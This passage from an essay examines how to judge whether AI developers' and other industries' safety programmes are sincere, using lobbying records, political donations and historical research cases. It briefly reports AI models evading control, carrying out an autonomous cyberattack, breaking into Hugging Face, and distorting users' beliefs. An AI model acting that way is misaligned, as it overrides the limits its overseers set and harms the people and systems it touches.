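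| A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025); the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 | Anthropic opposed the ban | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied for it |
| California's SB 53 (2025), which requires published safety policies and incident reports; now law | Anthropic endorsed it | OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it | Meta refused; xAI signed only the safety chapter |
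| An Illinois bill (2026) to protect developers from liability for some catastrophes | Anthropic opposed the protection | OpenAI supported it |

OpenAI has the widest gap between its general statements and its lobbying. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own from automatically counting as "high-risk". When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman, their former boss, kept calling for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

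OpenAI took the respectable position that safety rules for the most powerful models should come from the federal government because they concern national security. But when it advised the White House on federal policy in March 2025, it proposed a voluntary partnership with the government that would exempt developers from state laws. In August 2026 Altman wrote that the whole field would "have to coordinate on shared safety standards" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026), but he did not say in that statement whether the standards should be binding.

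Anthropic has been more consistent, though it also asked for changes that weakened SB 1047. It wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe rather than enforce safety standards beforehand. After legislators adopted some of its suggestions, it told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

Musk's support for SB 1047 counts in xAI's favour, but xAI later sued to block a California law requiring developers to describe their training data. Meta has resisted several of these rules, often openly. That may be bad for safety, but a company is not safety-washing when it opposes rules it never claimed to want.

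### Political spending

Developers and their leaders have also spent heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. The fund's largest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but Brockman told Wired that his political donations served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity.

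By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into funds to help state candidates friendly to the AI industry. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards.

Such donations are small compared with these companies' revenue. Anthropic's donation came to about half a day's revenue at the rate it had reported that month, so it was not much of a sacrifice.

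The policies the money supports are more informative than the amount. Anthropic's donation fits its public support for regulation. Brockman's donation fits OpenAI's recent lobbying better than it fits Altman's 2023 call for licences.

### Sincere opponents and self-interested supporters

A sincere company may oppose a bill because the bill is bad. Legislators can write rules that require useless tests or punish the wrong people. Some independent researchers opposed SB 1047, for example. An assessor can check whether the company named the clauses it disliked, proposed replacements that would protect the public about as well, and supported the bill once they were adopted. A company that opposes every bill, each time for a different reason, probably objects to being regulated at all.

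An insincere company may also support a rule because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the company. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that put American tobacco products under the Food and Drug Administration, while its main rivals opposed it. The rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for anyone to catch up with the leading brand.

Suppose a rule costs a large developer $5 million but brings it $8 million in extra sales by hampering a rival. The developer gains $3 million even if it doesn't care about safety. If the rule instead costs it $15 million, it loses $7 million, and will support the rule only if it values a safer industry at more than that.

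David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is a poor example of this because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely spares start-ups. But Anthropic already published a safety policy and system cards, so the law required it to change little, and its endorsement is only modest evidence of sincerity. Support for a rule that would make a company change its own plans would be stronger evidence.

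### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

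The bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If developers can also choose their evaluators, a company could keep rehiring lenient ones. The bill would also override some state laws.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, already before Congress. He argued that Anthropic's bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws later. He thought the company had put its business interests ahead of safety.

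Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill set out proposals the company had publicly advocated since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, added that legislators had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Some of Amodei's ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a circulated bill as what a company is asking for, so it was a bad sign that Anthropic had started from a compromise.

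The disagreement depends partly on what Congress would pass. If only a weak bill could pass, a sincere company might sensibly propose one. Hashim thought legislators were unusually open to strong rules, in which case Anthropic was compromising before anyone had asked it to.

The requirement of an imminent risk is the hardest part to reconcile with Anthropic's promises. Anthropic's own policy sets a lower bar, providing for delay when the company leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic has also said that it can't pause alone because competitors would continue, and a law with such a high bar would do little to stop them. The draft is therefore evidence against the company, though one draft doesn't cancel its earlier support for regulation.

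Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A stronger version would be welcome, but it would reveal less about the company's sincerity than the leaked draft did, because Anthropic wrote that draft for a few congressional offices and will write the next one knowing that its critics will read it.

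## How reliable the tests are

The main weakness of these tests is that historians and sociologists developed them by studying companies they already knew had deceived the public. A feature that appears in every tobacco programme may also appear in most honest ones. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *David Michaels on the Triumph Of Doubt*, David Michaels, an epidemiologist who ran the American workplace safety agency under Barack Obama, calls tobacco "the model" for corporate campaigns to spread doubt. Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' files public, but people rarely sue to see the files of a research programme that worked.

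Suppose 20 of 100 corporate research programmes are deceptive. The company chose the research topics in all 20, and also in 60 of the 80 honest ones. A historian who studied only the deceptive programmes would find this feature every time. But only 20 of the 80 programmes with this feature are deceptive, so an outsider who finds it in a new programme should raise their estimate of the chance of deception from 20 per cent to just 25.

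To learn how often the tests condemn a sincere programme, an assessor needs programmes that proved genuine.

### The Harvard review of fat and sugar

A dispute among historians shows how easily a common practice can look like wrongdoing. In 1967 three Harvard nutrition researchers published a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that treated fat as a more important cause of heart disease than sugar. The review did not disclose that the Sugar Research Foundation had paid for it. When researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, published the foundation's papers in 2016, some experts called them a smoking gun.

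The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disagreed. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), they pointed out that journals did not then require such disclosures and that food companies funded scientists on both sides. The Harvard group had also just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, which found that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry, but the sugar industry heard about it and paid the group to expand on it. In *Science AMA Series* (Johns, 2023), Johns told a reader that he had never taken money from the sugar industry.

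Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that the Harvard review had applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar, and that their own papers had never concluded that the review changed dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that members of Kearns's team had made much the same claim to journalists, for instance that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". They also said that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the industry's money.

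Both sides may be largely right. The Harvard researchers probably believed what they wrote, and the sugar industry chose them because they believed it, which is selective funding. The documents are therefore fair evidence about the sugar industry but not about the scientists. The missing disclosure, which attracted much of the publicity, is weak evidence about either, since omitting such disclosures was normal at the time.

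### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 American law began to require vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed people's health. Relations between the companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and both produced what Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides launched the Health Effects Institute to do the research instead. It typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers (28 of them in 2000).

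The sponsors agree on a board, which appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. One committee chooses studies by competition and the other reviews the results. The institute publishes all results, whether or not they suit the sponsors, together with the reviewers' commentary. It takes no position on policy, because its board worries that if it did, people would see later results as a defence of that position.

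Its best-known test concerned two studies of fine particles, tiny specks of pollution from engines, power stations and other sources. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found in 1993 that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a difference of 17 per cent between the most and least polluted of 50 cities. When the EPA used both studies to justify a new limit on fine particles in 1997, industry and members of Congress attacked the methods. Some demanded the raw data, which the researchers had collected under a promise of confidentiality.

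Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis and gave its team access to the data. The team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, audited a sample of the original records, repeated the calculations, and then tried other statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports the relative risk, which is the death rate in the most polluted city divided by that in the least polluted. Krewski's team got 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with 1.26 in the original analysis, and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study, compared with 1.17.

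The reanalysis also found that the link between fine particles and deaths became weaker, but did not disappear, when the team included sulphur dioxide or allowed for the similarity of neighbouring cities. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. That conclusion may have suited vehicle makers, since most American sulphur dioxide came from power stations. But a failure to reproduce the original results would have suited them much better, because it would have undermined the new limit.

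Legg and colleagues list "obtain and re-analyse raw data from unfavourable science" among the ways companies protect their profits. The institute did exactly this, so an assessor using the list as a checklist would have counted the reanalysis against the institute. The institute differed in that the original researchers had asked for the work, the sponsors did not choose the team, and the institute would have published any result.

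Most of the criticism concerns the original studies. *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010), written for a free-market campaign group, called relative risks of 1.26 and 1.17 weak and the resulting rules a costly failure. These risks are small compared with those for smoking, but a small increase in risk across whole cities can mean many deaths. Other critics called the Six Cities study "secret science" because outsiders could not see the data. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, a 2017 study using the much larger and more accessible Medicare records supported the Six Cities study's main conclusion.

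A fairer worry about the institute is that its sponsors help set its priorities and decide every five years whether to renew its funding, so they could cut off its money without interfering with any result. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, found that officials at both the EPA and the companies considered the research credible and objective. Because the two are opponents, their shared approval is better evidence than praise from a sponsor would be. The auditors also reported that the EPA considered at least 44 per cent of the research highly relevant to current regulation, so a good deal of it may have been less useful.

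The vehicle makers' payments don't prove that the companies were sincere, because the law would have made them test their emissions anyway. The institute shows that industry money can fund research with results unwelcome to industry when somebody else controls the research. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* suggests research funds that industry must pay into, but calls them only a partial solution.

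### Formaldehyde and nasal cancer

The Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology had 36 corporate sponsors and no government sponsor to balance them. In the late 1970s it paid Battelle, a contract laboratory in Ohio, to expose rats and mice to formaldehyde gas. Formaldehyde was an awkward chemical to find fault with because American industry had used about 6.4 billion pounds of it in 1978, much of it in glues for plywood and particle board.

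In October 1979, eight months before the tests were due to end, the Formaldehyde Institute, a trade body, told regulators that three rats had developed cancer in their nasal passages. Its medical chairman, John Clary, accepted that there was "a real biological effect" (Consumer Product Safety Commission, *Chemical Industry Test Results Show Formaldehyde Has Caused Cancer In Lab Animals*, 1979). He asked people not to draw further conclusions until the study was complete. This was a reasonable request, but a company trying to delay action would also make it.

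The toxicology institute published the study. *Induction of squamous cell carcinomas of the rat nasal cavity by inhalation* (1980) reported that after 18 months 36 of the 240 rats breathing 15 parts per million of formaldehyde had this cancer, while none of those breathing 2 or 6 parts did. *Carcinogenicity of formaldehyde in rats and mice after long-term inhalation exposure* (1983) gave the complete results, including milder nasal damage at every dose the rats received. Researchers at New York University found the same type of cancer in 10 of 100 rats at a similar dose.

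The early warning was less of a sacrifice than it looks. The commission had already nominated formaldehyde for government testing, due to start in 1980, so the tumours would probably have been discovered within a few years anyway. American law also required chemical companies to report evidence of a substantial risk to the EPA.

The industry was less helpful about regulation. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned formaldehyde foam insulation in 1982, manufacturers challenged the ban, and a federal court overturned it the next year, partly because the commission had relied heavily on this one rat study. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, now cites a "threshold-like dose response" in rats, meaning that tumours appear only above a certain concentration. This may be correct, and the original study gives it some support, but it also lets the industry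 use the result that damaged it most to argue that ordinary exposure is safe.

| Test | Health Effects Institute | Formaldehyde study |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private statements agree | Likely, since it publishes every result with a commentary | Partly shown: regulators heard about the first tumours before the study ended |
| Studies awkward questions | Yes, including pollution from its sponsors' engines | Yes, a chemical with a huge market |
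| Terms protect the researchers | Yes, sponsors have no part in choosing or reviewing studies | Unclear, though an outside laboratory did the tests |
| Can change a company's decisions | No, it can only inform regulators and companies | No, for the same reason |
| Publishes unwelcome findings | Yes | Yes |
| Lasts | Yes, for more than 40 years | Yes, the study ran to the end |
| Sponsors sacrifice something or support binding rules | Doubtful, because the law already required testing | Doubtful, because manufacturers fought the ban |

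Both programmes were genuine, yet neither passes every test. The test of power suits an ethics office inside a company, but a genuine research institute would fail it if it was never meant to have power over its sponsors. The formaldehyde case also shows that an industry's lobbying is poor evidence about the honesty of its laboratories. Two cases can't establish an error rate, and these two are well known partly because their results were unwelcome. An honest programme that finds its sponsor's product safe is much harder to recognise.

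### Programmes that copy the safeguards

The opposite mistake is to judge a programme sincere because it has the right rules. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World claimed to meet published standards for research with tobacco money, and Legg and colleagues think the claim undermined those standards. The International Life Sciences Institute, a research network funded by Coca-Cola and other food companies, describes itself as neutral and devoted to the public good. Mars, the confectionery company, left at the end of 2018 and complained about "advocacy-led studies", according to *Pushing partnerships*. Mars had its own reputation to protect, but unlike most critics, it had seen the network from inside.

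The test of contracts can also miss a problem, because the right to publish doesn't protect researchers from changes they don't know about. Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 election did well on this test, since the researchers took no money and controlled what they published. But Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, point out that Facebook made significant changes to its algorithm during the study, which became known only later. The changes may have reduced polarising content, and the researchers acknowledged that this could have affected their results. Facebook had good reason to adjust its feeds around an election, so the changes don't show that it meant to mislead anyone.

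### Bias without fraud

The tests are also likely to misjudge honest research that consistently leans one way. The best evidence for the funding effect comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often.

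These figures can arise without anyone falsifying data. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues list several other ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as framing the question, designing the trial and putting a favourable "spin" on the conclusions. The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on most standard quality checks, and they did better on one because they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment.

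Bero called the evidence "definitive", which is a bit strong, because the review rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Some of the difference may also reflect companies' good judgement in choosing to test drugs that already look promising. But this cannot explain why their conclusions fit their results less well.

The funding effect is a reason to discount a favourable study from any company. It doesn't help much in telling sincere companies from insincere ones, since it could appear in both.

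### Combining the tests

Every test makes mistakes, so an assessor has to combine several of them and give more weight to the better ones. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how. The assessor starts with the odds that a programme is sincere and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sincere ÷ chance if insincere).

Michaels (2020) writes in *Science for Sale*, from experience in government, that the instinct of corporations facing a possible danger is to "take the low road". A reader persuaded by this might start with odds of one to three, or a 25 per cent chance, that a programme is sincere. That figure and the others in the table are invented, and each row starts again from 25 per cent.

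| What an outsider learns | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Likelihood ratio | New chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has published ethical principles | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 26% |
| It has a safety committee | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 31% |
| The committee has delayed a product | 40% | 10% | 4 | 57% |
| It published a finding that cost it sales | 30% | 3% | 10 | 77% |
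| A senior manager privately called the programme public relations | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 6% |

Published principles barely change the odds that a programme is sincere, because nearly every company has them. A finding published at a loss to the company changes the odds a lot, but most sincere companies in the example never publish one. If an outsider looks for one and there is none, the chance that the programme is sincere falls only from 25 to 19 per cent. Passing a test can therefore be strong evidence of sincerity even when failing it is fairly weak evidence against it.

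The result depends on how much the company lost by publishing the finding. If the public would soon have heard about it anyway, as with formaldehyde, an insincere company might publish it 10 per cent of the time instead of 3. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to 3, and the updated chance that the programme is sincere falls from 77 to 50 per cent. Assessors who disagree about a company can use this calculation to find out whether they started from different odds or read the evidence differently.

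The calculation also assumes only two kinds of company. Robin Berjon uses "ethicswishing" for the belief that a commitment to being ethical and an understanding of technology are enough. A company with this belief might publish an embarrassing finding in good faith and then do nothing useful about it. It would score well on tests of motive and badly on tests of effect, a difference that a single probability of sincerity would hide.

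### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something to what the assessor already knows. Suppose a company gives its ethics office a right of review, runs a confidential reporting line and offers a training course, and that each is twice as common at sincere companies. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8, which raises a 25 per cent chance of sincerity to 73 per cent. But if companies buy all three as a package from one consultant, the second and third add nothing, so the combined ratio is only 2 and the chance rises to 40 per cent.

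Most related tests overlap only partly. In the table, a delayed product has a ratio of 4 and a costly finding a ratio of 10. Among companies that have delayed a product, perhaps half of the sincere ones and a tenth of the insincere ones also publish a costly finding. The ratio for the finding is then 5 instead of 10, and multiplying the two ratios gives 20 instead of 40.

Counting evidence of the same act more than once can make a company look worse or better than it is. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power and the anonymous accounts of the same shortage make it more certain that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team too little, but they describe one failure. Similarly, Anthropic decided to show METR its private risk report and let METR publish a critical review. An assessor who counted the access, the review and the resulting disclosures as three separate acts of candour would give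 the company too much credit.

### Does the tobacco comparison fit AI?

Tobacco companies denied the main danger of their product for decades. AI developers publicise some of the dangers of theirs, and several of their leaders have signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. A test that looks only for concealment would be too lenient on them, because a developer can openly discuss one hazard while saying little about another, just as Exxon was franker with climate scientists than with newspaper readers.

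AI models also differ from cigarettes as products. Safety research can improve an AI model, but an honest study of cigarettes could do little for a tobacco company except reduce its sales. Drugs and cars are better comparisons here because both are useful and dangerous, and their makers have to test them. Research on these products has produced both the funding effect and the Health Effects Institute.

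The comparison makes AI developers look better than it should in one way. Independent scientists linked smoking to cancer without the companies' help, because they could count smokers and deaths. Heiss and Freiling argue that social media platforms have far more control, since outsiders cannot examine their algorithms and data as they could the ingredients of a food. AI developers are somewhere in between, since anyone can question a public chatbot but outsiders need permission to study an unreleased model. A lack of outside evidence against a developer is therefore less reassuring than it would have been for a cigarette maker. European law now requires the largest platforms to share data with approved researchers, but early reports found that many platforms rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason.

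Tafani goes much further than the tobacco comparison in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*. She argues that while artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) doesn't exist, work on aligning AI with human values is ethics-washing and distracts people from regulation. She is right that companies can present a political question as a technical one. But OpenAI's models did real damage when they broke into Hugging Face, and trying to keep a model within its task is a sensible response whether or not the model counts as generally intelligent. If alignment research is a distraction by definition, it could never count in a developer's favour.

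### The costs of blanket suspicion

Bietti warned in 2020 that anger at ethics-washing had led to "ethics bashing", in which critics reduced ethics to company boards and voluntary schemes and so dismissed moral philosophy too. A recent example is Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), which describes the history of professional philosophy as largely one of "sell-outs" who defend the rich and powerful. Some philosophers no doubt fit that description, but it doesn't help readers identify which ones.

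Suspecting every company does practical harm. Sincere companies make sacrifices to show their sincerity partly because the public gives them some credit for it. If the public regards every safety programme as a trick, a company that publishes an embarrassing result harms itself and gains no trust in return. Good researchers may also refuse to work at a company if their acquaintances will assume they are there for show.

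The philosopher Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, raises a different objection in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026). He condemns ethics-washing, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But he thinks that blaming AI can be a way of whitewashing ourselves, which he calls "us-washing". He recalls a note on the back of a railway station's cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who already treated one another's smiles as an instrument should not be surprised to have built machines that commiserate on demand, and he holds consumers responsible too.

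Harcourt's argument bears on company programmes, although he does not discuss them. If users prefer conversations that distort their beliefs, as they tended to in Anthropic's study, they share some of the blame when developers supply them. The developer is more to blame, though, because it has the figures and decides what to build, while each customer sees only their own conversations.

People who favour suspicion can reply that the two mistakes are not equally bad. Distrusting a sincere company may waste some money on audits and hurt its staff's feelings, but trusting an insincere one may lead to deaths, as it did for many smokers. If wrongly trusting a company is nine times as bad as wrongly distrusting it, outsiders should rely on its word only when they are more than 90 per cent sure that it is sincere. If they start out 25 per cent sure, no single piece of evidence in the table would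 make them that confident.

This is a good argument for outsiders to act cautiously, but it doesn't bear on whether they should believe a company is sincere. They can think it probably is and still insist that somebody independent check its work. A sincere company should have little to fear from such a check, provided the auditors don't publish details that would help attackers.
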